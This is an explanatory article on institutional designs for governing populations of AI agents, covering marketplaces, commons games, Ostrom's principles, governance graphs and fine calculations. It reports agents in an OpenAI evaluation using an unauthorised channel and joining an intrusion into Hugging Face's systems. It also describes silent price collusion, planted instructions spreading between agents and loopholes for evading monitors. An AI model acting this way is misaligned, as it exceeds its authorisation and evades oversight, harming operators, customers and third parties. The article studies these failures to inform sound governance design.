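# Governing populations of AI agents: institutional designs, mixed human-agent communities and lessons from online platforms

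## What is a population of AI agents, and why would it need governing?

The governance of AI agent populations is a field of research and policy concerned with the rules that should bind AI agents when many of them, run by different people and firms, act in the same place. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as posting, buying or editing. It plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans again. The field is young, and much of its evidence consists of preprints and small simulations from 2025 and 2026.

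### Agents on one marketplace

In November 2026 Amazon extended AWS Marketplace, where companies buy software and related services, so that a customer's agent can find a product, review the contract terms, check the vendor's security records and pay. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reported that each customer sets the agent's budget and decides which purchases still go to a person. Software already does some of the selling elsewhere. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes retailers whose pricing systems respond to competitors' live prices many times a day. Now suppose that five firms send purchasing agents to one marketplace, where a dozen vendors' selling agents set prices and negotiate.

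Each firm here is an operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent, sets its goal and can switch it off. The agents form an agent population because each agent's actions change the conditions the others face. If some vendors keep human sales staff who bargain in the same channels under the same rules, the marketplace becomes a mixed community, in which people and agents both act as members. Someone who only tells an agent what to buy is its user.

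The company that runs the marketplace publishes terms, settles disputes and decides who may trade. A lasting set of rules and roles like this is an institution. Reid and colleagues give an example of why a buyer might want one. A firm authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises a few days into negotiations that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit. The firm cannot reverse the sale alone, so its practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period in the rules would have given the firm time to catch the mistake.

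Some expectations are not in the written terms. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct whose breach others disapprove of or punish, for instance that a selling agent does not invent rival bids. A sanction is a penalty or reward attached to conduct, such as a suspension from trading or a bonus for reliable delivery. The governance architecture is how all these parts are arranged: who makes, applies, enforces and changes the rules, and for whom. On this marketplace, one company does nearly all of these jobs. On a wiki or in an open-source project, the members may do them, and on the open internet perhaps nobody does.

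### From harmless agents to harmful outcomes

Developers mostly try to make each agent well behaved by training and testing one model in conversation with one user. This may not be enough to keep a population of agents in order. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that "alignment of parts does not entail alignment of the whole", where alignment means that a system acts as its makers and users intend. They support this with conceptual argument rather than experiments, so the strength of their case depends on whether one can identify mechanisms that turn harmless agents into a harmful group.

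Collusion is one problem that can arise in a population of AI agents. Suppose a marketplace forbids price-fixing, and each selling agent is told to maximise its own firm's margin. Each agent sees in past sales that rivals match price cuts, so a cut gains nothing, and that they often follow price rises. Prices settle above the competitive level and customers pay the difference, although no agent has sent another a message and no operator has asked for a cartel. Reid and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical scenario and cite a precedent in German petrol retailing, where Assad and colleagues found that margins rose in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms did not run on language models, but experimenters have since produced collusion between language-model agents in simulated markets.

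Agents can also exhaust a shared resource. Reid and colleagues imagine a team of agents with a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent's task goes better if it spends freely, and none has a reason to save. The credits run out well before the reset, and every task stalls, including those of the agents that spent little. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of language-model agents drawing on one energy reserve, attributes the failure to the cumulative effect of the withdrawals, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

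Finally, errors can spread from one agent to another. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may interpret a field labelled "deadline" differently, each act correctly on its own interpretation, and pass the result to a third firm's agent, with no firm seeing the whole chain. The problem is worse when many agents run on the same model, because one flaw can appear in all of them at once. An attacker can also spread malicious instructions from agent to agent by planting them in a text that each agent reads and repeats to the next.

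In a real case from July 2026, agents together did something their operator had not planned. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work in isolation in an internal cybersecurity evaluation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that the agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed their own conventions. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain information about the evaluation. The coordination clearly mattered, but the episode is poor evidence that individually harmless agents can be harmful together, because all the agents had one operator and nobody has established that each would have behaved well alone.

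### The case for good agents and ordinary law

A sceptic can answer that none of this calls for new institutions, because every agent on the marketplace has an operator, and contract, consumer and competition law already bind operators. If a firm's agent overspends, the firm is in much the same position as if a junior buyer had overspent. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president in charge of AWS Marketplace, made a similar point about purchasing when he told Shao that the buyer is responsible for setting the guardrails. Reid and colleagues concede much of this. Organisations have long coordinated fallible people by limiting permissions, separating the person who proposes a payment from the one who approves it, keeping records and vetting suppliers, and they can extend these practices to agents.

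The sceptic can also argue that such populations are still rare and that institutions have drawbacks. When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026, they found that firms rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), which examines what kinds of collective failure a change of rules can repair, warns that institutions require extra computation and introduce new ways to fail.

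Legal remedies depend on someone noticing a harm and tracing it to an operator. Tracing is hard when each firm records only what happens in its own systems. Operators profit from silent collusion, so they have little reason to report it, and it leaves no messages for an investigator to find. People may also fail to notice a loss, and so never complain about it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, with no human approval along the way, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market that randomly assigned participants a stronger or weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model obtained $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and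 4.06 on a seven-point scale on which 4 was even-handed. This evidence is limited, since it comes from a friendly pilot with volunteers from one office.

An operator that delegates a purchase to an agent is still bound by the law, so Anthropic's conclusion that legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet" goes too far. Ordinary law works best in cases like the server order, where a known firm made a known mistake, and worst where many acceptable acts add up to harm. *Cooperative AI and Governance*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's summary of expert discussions held in 2024, reached the compatible view that each system's conduct remains important, but the environment in which the systems meet also needs attention.

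### Two games

The public goods game is a standard economics experiment for situations in which sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off. Four players hold 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among the four, regardless of what each put in. If all contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each ends with the original 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the pot grows from 60 to 96 and each player receives 24. The player who held back, whom economists call a free-rider, also keeps the original 20 and ends with 44.

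A player who contributes *c* when the group contributes *C* in total ends with 20 − *c* + 0.4*C*. A token in the pot is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so a player gains 0.6 by keeping it. Keeping all 20 tokens gains a player 12, whatever the others do. A player who contributes all 20 when nobody else contributes ends with 8. The same conflict between individual and group interest arises for any multiplier above 1 and below the number of players. A fine of more than 12 tokens for contributing nothing would make full contribution the better of the two choices, as long as somebody detects the free-rider and collects the fine. Detection and collection also take resources, and each player would rather leave them to another.

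Reports of faulty or fraudulent agents on the marketplace are a public good. Writing one takes the reporting firm time and causes it some embarrassment, while every trader gains from the warning.

In the commons game, players take from a shared resource instead of contributing to one. Suppose four fishers share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next season, up to 100 again. If each takes 12 tonnes, 52 remain and the lake refills, so they can continue indefinitely. If each takes 25, the lake is empty after one season. If one takes 25 while the others keep to 12, the stock falls to 39 and recovers to 78. A second such season leaves 17, which recovers to 34, too little for the same catches a third time. By then the heavy fisher has 50 tonnes and each of the others has 24. The commons game therefore adds time to the problem, because taking too much now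 leaves less to share later. Piatti and colleagues built a similar simulation, called GovSim, in which language models managed a fishery, a pasture and a pollution limit. According to Reid and colleagues' summary of the results, models given neutral instructions ran the resource down quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available.

### Where the subject comes from

Research on governing AI agents draws on two older literatures. Computer scientists studied open multi-agent systems, which agents from different designers can enter and leave, well before language models became capable enough to act as agents. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* lists the instruments this research established: protocols, organisations, norms, monitoring and shared records. Political scientists and economists studied why groups of people with a common interest so often fail to act on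 it, and why some succeed. Elinor Ostrom showed that communities could keep up cooperation over shared resources through rules they monitored and enforced. Törnberg builds on her work and on that of the economist Douglass North, who separated formal rules from informal norms. He warns that human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, so it is only a hypothesis that what worked for human communities such as fishing villages will work for software agents.

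In 2025 and 2026, these ideas could be applied to new networks of agents. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulator released in 2025, put agents for customers and businesses in a shared market, on the grounds that nobody can understand such a market by studying agents in isolation. Moltbook, a social network for agents, appeared in early 2026. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) saw it as an early glimpse of much larger populations and urged developers to put as much effort into agent institutions as into agents. Their model is the courtroom, which works because "judge" and "jury" are defined roles that different people can fill, and they expect people and agents to fill such roles side by side. Policy bodies made more practical proposals. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles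 and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* called for standard agent IDs, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring, incident reports, and incentives such as liability and insurance.

### When does a population become a society?

Writers often refer to agent "societies", usually without defining the term. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a definition with four conditions. One is that members have individualised objectives, so that each pursues its own or its user's interests even when they conflict with the system's. Traders who each want a profit meet this condition, but a planner, a coder and a reviewer that exist only to produce one program do not. Another is that the society has rules and governance, which determine what members may do and see, how disputes are resolved and what happens after a breach.

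The third condition is autonomy, which means that the agents themselves must make most of the decisions. Conventional trading bots execute strategies that people wrote, so Lee and colleagues regard an exchange full of them as a society of the firms behind the bots. The last condition, scale and complexity, requires a large population in sustained interaction. Three agents haggling over a price are too few. A commercial chatbot may have billions of users, but its conversations don't interact with one another. Lee and colleagues argue that no true agent society exists yet by this standard. The imagined marketplace would meet the first two conditions. It would meet the third only to the extent that the firms let their agents buy without approval, and it would fail the fourth because it has only 17 agents.

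The most disputable part of the proposal concerns agents at large on the internet. Such agents may post, search and negotiate for their users all day, but Lee and colleagues deny that they form a society, because they share no protocol, norms or means of settling disputes. This definition is reasonable and usefully separates a crowd from a community. But a crowd can acquire norms by itself, including bad ones, as the OpenAI agents of July 2026 did when they developed conventions and a division of labour that no one had given them. Lee and colleagues also do not say how many agents a society needs, or how extensive their shared rules must be. And because the definition requires governance, it excludes ungoverned agents, which can still collude, drain a shared resource or pass on an error. The plainer word "population" is therefore better for discussing who should govern them.

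## What kinds of governance can a population of agents have?

On the imagined marketplace, one company wrote the rules, enforced them and settled disputes. Other populations could divide this work differently. Researchers have proposed designs ranging from a single controlling program to a constitution with courts.

### Six questions about any design

Suppose ten operators run five agents each and share a computing quota of 3,000 units a day. Each agent can use up to 100 units a day, so if all 50 run at full speed from midnight, the quota runs out at 2:24 p.m. Today 20 agents, belonging to four operators, have urgent work that needs 100 units each. The other 30 have routine work that could use 100 units each but needs only 30. The necessary work totals 2,900 units, so the quota is enough if the agents with routine work use only what they need.

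Any design for governing these agents must settle who makes the rules. The operators might vote on shares, or the company that sells the quota might set them. Someone must also detect and punish breaches, but it need not be whoever makes the rules. The design must also settle who belongs, because a share of 60 units each works only while there are 50 agents. Finally, the rules need a way to change, such as a vote, an announcement or a new round of bids, because different operators may have urgent work tomorrow.

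Designs also differ in where a rule acts. An operator can instruct its agent to use no more than 60 units, which puts the rule inside the agent and works only if the model follows it. A meter that blocks the 61st unit acts on the interaction and works whatever the agent's instructions are. A rule can also act at entry, for example by admitting only agents whose operators have proved their identity, so that there is someone to penalize for later violations.

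Finally, people can write the rules, approve individual decisions, take part as ordinary members or only pay for the agents. Törnberg holds that people must keep legitimate authority over collective objectives, priorities and acceptable risks. That requirement doesn't settle how much of the daily work they hand over to agents.

### Seven families of governance

Certain answers to these questions tend to occur together. The seven families in the table are a synthesis of several literatures, and no single source lists them in this form. A real system can belong to more than one family.

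| Family | Who makes and changes the rules | Who detects and punishes breaches | Who may join | Where rules mainly act | Place of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central orchestrator | Whoever runs it | The orchestrator | Agents it accepts | Inside agents and on interactions | Set its goals and can switch it off |
| Platform | The platform's owner | Its meters and moderators | Anyone who accepts the terms | On interactions | Staff write rules and hear complaints |
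| Market | The exchange sets the rules; bids set the prices | The exchange, which holds deposits | Anyone who can pay | On interactions and at the entrance | Fund agents and set budgets |
| Self-governing commons | The members | Members, or monitors who answer to them | Those the members admit | On interactions | Members, or voters on their agents' behalf |
| Constitution | An assembly, within fixed limits | Separate enforcers and judges | Those who meet its conditions | On interactions | Ratify it and hold some offices |
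| Federation | Each authority, for its own members | Each authority, with a joint body for disputes between them | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Registration and liability | Legislatures and regulators | Regulators, courts and injured parties | Agents with a registered operator | At the entrance, and on the operator after a harm | Operators pay; officials and judges decide |

An orchestrator is a program, often an AI agent, that assigns tasks and resources to other agents. It would ask each agent what its work needs, grant 100 units to those with urgent work and 30 to the rest, and revise the grants within seconds if something changed. No other kind of governance reaches the best division so directly. But the orchestrator has to know the true needs, and every operator gains by calling its work urgent. If they all do, the orchestrator receives requests for 5,000 units and cannot tell which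 work is really urgent. This is less of a problem where one organisation runs every agent and can inspect them all. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues also warn that an orchestrator with access to all information and tools brings back the single powerful system that developers hoped to avoid by dividing work among limited agents. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates, having several check one another, and referring decisions that affect safety to people.

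A platform sets terms and enforces them on everyone who uses it, usually without directing their work. The company that sells the quota might cap each agent at 60 units and use a meter to reject further requests. The cap is easy to run and does not depend on anyone's honesty, but it ignores need. The urgent agents fall 800 units short in total, while the routine ones spend 900 units on work that could wait. A cap per agent also invites a Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence by entering a system under many false or duplicate identities. Here an operator that registers five more agents doubles its allowance. A cap of 300 units per operator removes that incentive, provided the platform can tell operators apart.

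The case for giving a third party this power is that nobody else can change all the operators' incentives at once. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of each agent as a move in a game among owners. Each owner chooses the design that serves it best, and the resulting mix can harm everyone, so the paper calls for a mediator to realign the incentives. A platform can change incentives in many ways. *House Rules* describes a testbed with a poker tournament, a code market and a public chat, where experimenters can vary how the system scores agents, whether they can review trades, who pays and whose identity is visible. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a governance graph, which is a public, machine-readable chart of permitted moves and penalties. None of this protects operators from a platform owner that uses its power for its own profit.

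A market divides the quota by price. As the price of a unit rises, operators with routine work cut back to 30 units per agent, while those with urgent work keep buying. An operator that exaggerates its needs has to pay for the extra units. Deposits can cover conduct that prices do not. For example, an operator might lodge $1,000 and lose it if its agents take units without paying. Markets work badly when the poorest operator has the most urgent work, because a rich operator can outbid it for a routine job. Operators can also collude to keep bids low, or buy up units to shut out a rival. A deposit also does not show that an agent is reliable. Ruan (2026) points out in *Governance by Design* that a wealthy operator can put up a large deposit for a badly prepared agent, while a poor one can afford little for an excellent agent.

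In a self-governing commons, those who use the resource make the rules. The ten operators might give every agent 60 units, let routine agents lend what they do not need, and appoint some members to check the usage log. Members who know the work can spot false claims of urgency that a meter would not detect. But negotiation takes time, and lending requires members to stay long enough for lenders to expect repayment. Punishment by fellow members may also reduce cooperation. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option of paying to punish another player, which raises contributions in human groups, lowered them in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible.

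A majority can abuse a commons. The six operators with routine work outnumber the four with urgent work, and their 30 agents are just enough to use up the quota, so they could vote all of it to themselves. A constitution with separated powers limits what a majority may do and has different bodies make, apply and interpret the rules. It might guarantee each operator 150 units and let an assembly divide the rest. A metering program would apply the division but could not change it, and a panel would hear appeals from operators who think they were wrongly cut off. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes such a design, with laws written as programs that execute automatically on a blockchain. These checks take time and money, and three bodies may be excessive for 50 agents. The separation also gives little protection if one company's model runs all three.

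A federation splits authority among several bodies, each with its own members and some freedom to choose its rules. Political scientists call this polycentric. The operators might form groups of four, three and three, with 1,200, 900 and 900 units. One group could auction its units and another take turns, while a joint council arranges transfers between groups. A mistake in one group then stops at most 20 agents, and the groups can copy rules that work elsewhere. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports such arrangements with James Scott's argument that central schemes fail when they suppress local practical knowledge. But if the four operators with urgent work are all in the first group, they need 2,000 units and have 1,200, so they depend on the council to transfer the other 800. Members may also move to the most lenient group. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) simulates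 30 language-model agents that can found, join and leave groups, and counts the outcome as polycentric only when at least two groups of workable size exist at once.

Under registration and liability, operators divide the quota by contract, and the state deals with breaches afterwards. The contract allows each operator 300 units, and an operator whose agents take more must compensate the others. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants model registries as well as agent IDs, so that agents can be traced to those responsible. The penalty has to fall on the operator because, as Reid and colleagues note, dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, whose identity may be temporary. A claim against the operator remains valid after the agent is deleted, and a court can enforce the law against operators who never accepted any common rules. However, harms are difficult to trace, and damages may arrive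 a year after the urgent work missed its deadline.

For a quota this simple, it would probably be enough to meter and cap each operator's use and give operators the right to lend unused units. This combines a platform with a small commons, and both are enforceable under contract law.

### Ostrom's eight principles

Of the seven families, the commons has the most direct support from research on how people share resources. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her Nobel lecture, cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world. They challenge the presumption that governments always organise and protect such resources better than users do. In experiments, simply letting participants talk reduced overharvesting, contrary to the predictions of game theory. From cases of long-lasting commons she had derived eight design principles,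 which she published in 1990:

1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows what the resource is and who may draw on it.
2. **Benefits in proportion to costs.** What members may take suits local conditions and reflects the labour, materials or money they put in.
3. **Collective choice.** Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
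5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and number of offences.
6. **Conflict resolution.** Members have quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes.
7. **A recognised right to organise.** Outside authorities do not overturn the rules that members make.
8. **Nested layers.** Where a resource belongs to a larger system, small units sit within larger ones, each with its own tasks.

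The first principle is hard to apply to software because agents can be copied, which makes a list of agents a weaker boundary than a list of operators. Collective choice is even harder to apply. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* defines this principle in terms of "most individuals affected by harvesting and protection rules". For the shared quota, these could be the 50 agents, the ten operators or the people waiting for the work, and each reading produces a different electorate. Among people, the choice matters because rules have less legitimacy, and are more likely to be broken, when outsiders or powerful insiders impose them, according to *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize organisation's summary of Ostrom's work. It is an open question whether agents respond to legitimacy, but their operators may.

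### From principles to rules for software

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis turned six of the eight principles into formal rules for software agents. The rules were meant for systems without a central controller, in which agents compete for resources and make errors, both deliberate and accidental. They argue that in such systems it is more important for the method of allocation to last than for any one allocation to be optimal.

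They wrote the rules in the Event Calculus, a logic for tracking how events change what is true. A statement such as "agent 7 is a member" becomes true when one event happens and stays true until another event ends it. A simplified version for the quota could work as follows. When the institution grants a member 60 units, the member gains permission to take 60. If a monitor reports that it took 75, its sanction level rises from 0 to 1. At level 3 its membership ends, so it loses the power to request more. A successful appeal lowers the level. A program can therefore work out at any moment what each agent may do. But the logic treats the monitor's report as true, so a false report also leads to a sanction.

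*From Firms to Computation* (2025) models graduated sanctions using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, but both serve longer if both betray than if both stay silent. A player who betrays receives an extra penalty of λ*k*, where *k* grows with that player's record of violations and λ sets how much each increase in *k* adds to the penalty.

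Under the quota, an agent that takes 100 units when its share is 60 gains 40. With λ at 15 units, the penalty is 15 when *k* is 1, 30 when it is 2 and 45 when it is 3, which exceeds the gain. An agent that plans ahead might avoid even the early breaches, because they raise the penalty for later ones. The institution can also let *k* decay over time, so that an old mistake stops counting. However, an operator can reset *k* to zero by deleting the agent and starting a copy, unless the institution ties the record to the operator.

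*Deliberative Curation* (2026) addresses this difficulty with a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Many agents carry no memory from one session to the next and lose little when others disapprove of them, so the protocol adds technical enforcement to deterrence. It also separates faults from misconduct. An agent that submits duplicates because of a software bug goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but its tally of offences does not rise. The same rule would suit an agent on the shared quota that is stuck repeating requests, since a fine would not fix the fault.

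Researchers can now test such rules on language models before using them on a live system. The simulator in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) draws on Ostrom's principles and has separate modules for harvesting, individual punishment, learning from others and group decisions. Agents have to infer what rewards their choices bring, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by recalling a textbook game.

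### How published classifications divide the field

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept one set of rules. Open environments have no central authority. The ten operators are in the federated tier if they sign an agreement about the quota and in the open tier if they do not. This classification is useful to a firm that needs to know which controls it can apply by itself. But the federated tier covers both rules that members negotiate and rules that a mediating company sets, so it does not distinguish a commons from a platform. The framework also does not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents or examine people who break the agreed rules, such as an operator who knowingly tells its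 agents to overdraw the quota.

Engineers may prefer to start from a system's components. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) catalogues 46 design patterns, or reusable solutions to common problems, in 12 categories. Eleven suit agents that carry out narrow tasks, 22 suit agents that pursue goals more independently, and 13 suit communities. People and agents can fill the same formal roles in these communities, and tokens record each participant's duties, permissions and prohibitions. On the quota, an agent might hold a permit for 60 units and a duty to report its use, and the record would show who delegated each. Only five patterns concern governance: compliance, access control, audit trails, languages for writing policies, and privacy in shared training. The catalogue has no separate pattern for sanctions, appeals or changing the rules, so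 it suits a company that has already decided these matters better than ten operators who have not.

A third approach is to classify the problems. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues name six failures that can reappear when agents share resources: free-riding, over-extraction, miscoordination, costly enforcement, punishment cascades and failures of repair. A failure of repair would be the meter continuing to lock out an agent after its operator had fixed it. They also separate a sanction from the functions that make it understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, which is a useful corrective to designs that consist mainly of penalties. Still, identifying a failure does not settle which institution to build, because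 over-extraction can occur under an orchestrator, in a market or in a commons. The researchers describe their diagram of mechanisms, which runs from social norms to interaction protocols, as work in progress.

The most ambitious scheme draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every viable society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, integrate its members and preserve its values. Ruan subdivides each function into the same four, which gives sixteen institutions, including a legislature, a judiciary and a body that passes values on to new agents. For the quota, securing resources would mean paying for the units, and pursuing goals would mean deciding which work comes first. Ruan prefers Parsons to Ostrom, arguing that her framework concentrates on particular sets of rules and provides no systematic way to check for missing functions.

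Ruan then split each institution into four parts and looked for all 64 parts in public documents about OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and the services around it. The paper reports that at most 19 per cent were present and that no institution coordinated with any other, but its sensitivity range of 17 to 30 per cent seems to contradict the "at most". More importantly, the score measures OpenClaw against Parsons's list and cannot show that the missing institutions are necessary. Ruan calls the mapping a heuristic and accepts that the case for all sixteen institutions would weaken if an agent network with fewer than eight stayed cooperative and aligned with human aims.

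Parsons also assumed that the parts of a society tend to fit together, but competing agents may treat institutions as obstacles to get around. Ruan acknowledges this and leaves it to game theory and related fields to make the institutions resistant to such agents. The scheme also leaves mostly open who should hold power. Its legislature could be a founder who decides alone, a vote of the members or a forum for everyone affected, and these could divide the shared quota of 3,000 units in three very different ways.

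## How can rules be enforced from outside the agents?

Rules that act outside the agents, as the meter on the shared quota does, need not rely on the agents' good character. They can work by regimentation, which makes a breach impossible, as a turnstile does for passengers without a ticket. They can also work by enforcement, which leaves a breach possible but penalizes it, as an inspector does on a train.

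### Scenes, roles and permitted messages

Research on electronic institutions, which flourished in the early 2000s, mostly took the turnstile approach. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presented software that stands between agents and enforces an institution's rules as they interact. The software can run any institution that a designer specifies in a companion tool called ISLANDER, so the same program could serve an auction house or a booking office.

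The designer divides the activity into scenes, such as registration, negotiation and payment in a marketplace. Each scene has roles, and at each point a role may send only certain messages. In the negotiation scene, a buyer asks for a price, a seller makes an offer, and the buyer accepts or declines. The payment scene can begin only after the buyer accepts. All of an agent's messages pass through a program called its governor, which checks them against the current state of the scene. If a seller sends an invoice before the buyer has accepted, the governor does not deliver it. Because the governor blocks the message, nobody has to detect a breach later or argue about a penalty.

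A governor needs rules that a program can test. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) says that software can check compliance in agent organisations automatically only if someone has encoded the norms explicitly and formally. "No invoice before an acceptance" is easy to encode, while "no misleading offers" is not. Language models make compliance harder to check because they write free text, where older agents used a fixed vocabulary. A governor can confirm that an offer contains a price, but it may miss that the product description contains a hint to a rival.

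Engineers used this approach to rebuild a commercial hotel information system, which ran in ten hotels with 2,040 rooms. But its agents carried out the hotels' own workflows, so the system did not have to withstand strangers trying to get around the rules.

A governor of this kind cannot handle price-fixing. If three sellers offer the same high price week after week, each offer is a valid message from the right role in the right scene. The harm comes from the pattern of offers, so the institution needs a monitor that can look back over several weeks and a penalty to apply when the monitor finds such a pattern.

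### A governance graph at work

Two papers from 2026, both titled *Institutional AI* and by the same group of researchers, develop the governance graph for this purpose. The theoretical paper treats each state in the graph as a standing an agent can have, such as Active, Warning, Fined or Suspended. A public file called the manifest lists the states, the permitted moves between them, the evidence that triggers each move and the penalty that follows. The rules use a grammar that Crawford and Ostrom devised for human institutions. A full rule specifies who it covers, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and the penalty for breaking it (the "or else"). An instruction in a prompt usually lacks this penalty.

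Two programs apply the manifest. The Oracle reads public records and opens a case, with evidence attached, when the records match a published condition. The Controller checks that the manifest allows the proposed move, carries it out, applies any penalty and adds an entry to an append-only log. This also means that agents don't have to punish one another. In the group's experiment, the Oracle uses fixed thresholds instead of a language model, so the same records always produce the same case.

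Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar each have an agent selling similar software licences, which cost 50 each to supply. When the agents compete, the price is 60, and each agent sells seven licences a week and makes a profit of 70. They then begin to collude silently, and prices gradually rise to 75. Each agent now sells four licences a week and makes a profit of 100. The manifest forbids two or more sellers from keeping their prices above 70 and within 2 per cent of each other for four weeks.

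After four weeks of pricing at 75, the Oracle opens a case against each agent, and the Controller moves all three from Active to Warning, which carries no fine. Ash returns to 60, and its warning expires after two clean weeks. Birch and Cedar stay at 75, so the Controller moves them to Fined and takes 35 per cent of their weekly profit. If they keep their prices there, the fine rises to 75 per cent and then 100 per cent, and finally the Controller suspends them for five weeks. If they cut their prices instead, two clean weeks earn them a credit, which they can spend to reduce the fine and work their way back to Active. This gives fined agents more reason to improve.

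A designer could use only two states, Active and Suspended, with about three settings to choose. But a small pricing anomaly would bring the same penalty as a deliberate cartel. The theoretical paper estimates that a version with four states needs at least 18 settings, any of which could be chosen wrongly.

The licence market's manifest contains a few loopholes. An agent could collude for four weeks, accept the warning, behave for two weeks and start again, gaining 120 every six weeks without ever paying a fine. Keeping warnings on the record would fix that, but the agents could also charge 75, 77 and 79, which are more than 2 per cent apart, or keep public prices low and quietly divide the customers. Publishing the threshold helps honest sellers comply, but it also lets dishonest ones see how far they can go. Both papers recognise such loopholes and call for adversarial testing to find them.

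The monitor can also flag innocent agents. If a supplier's price rise lifts the cost of a licence from 50 to 65, three honest sellers may all move to 75, and the Oracle will open a case against each. The experimental paper uses thresholds chosen to keep false alarms low, although they miss some early collusion. Neither paper's graph contains a state in which an agent can appeal.

### How large must the fine be?

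The theoretical paper starts with the simple case in which every breach leads to a sanction. A fine of 31 would then deter the licence sellers, who each gain 30 a week by colluding.

Monitors miss things, so the experimental *Institutional AI* paper adds *p*, the chance that a breach leads to a sanction. Let *S* be the size of the sanction. An agent that colludes can expect to earn 100 − *pS*, and an agent that competes earns 70. Colluding is the worse choice when

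100 − *pS* < 70, which means *pS* > 30, or *S* > 30/*p*.

To deter collusion, the fine must exceed 60 if the detection chance is 0.5, 150 if it is 0.2, and 600 if it is 0.05. Fines that take a share of weekly profit may therefore be too small. Even a fine of the whole week's profit takes only 100 from a colluding seller, which is a deterrent only if the detection chance is above 0.3. Suspension can add to the sanction, since a suspended seller also loses future sales.

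The formula compares the gain from one round with the chance of a sanction within a monitoring window, which may last several rounds, so the gain should be counted over the whole window. If the Oracle needs four weeks of data, a seller has gained 120 before it can be sanctioned. With a 0.2 chance of a sanction over those four weeks, the fine must exceed 600.

False alarms also raise the fine needed to deter collusion. If a seller that competes honestly has a chance *q* of receiving the same fine, competing is worth 70 − *qS*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*S* > 30. With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.05, the fine must exceed 200. If the monitor accuses honest and colluding sellers equally often, no fine is large enough to deter collusion.

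The experimental paper stresses that the condition does not require an agent to care about the rules. But the agent must pursue profit consistently, know or learn roughly how likely and how large the sanction is, and weigh it against the gain. A language model may do none of this reliably, and might react more to the wording of a warning than to the size of a fine. The condition also assumes that the penalty reaches someone who can pay, and *S* shrinks if an operator can escape a fine by replacing its agent. And the agent must be unable to lower *p* by hiding evidence or corrupting the monitor.

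### Language-model firms in a Cournot market

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. The experimental paper adapts a version by Lin and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language-model agents divided such a market between them without being told to. Two firms can each make two products, A and B. If the firms together make *Q* units of a product, it sells for 100 − *Q*/2. One firm's costs are 40 per unit of A and 50 per unit of B, and the other's are 50 for A and 40 for B.

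If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63 a unit, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less, its most profitable output is 60 units, which sell for 70 each and earn it 1,800 a round. Customers then pay more and buy less. The firms can divide the market this way without exchanging a message, because each can see from past rounds which product the other has stopped making.

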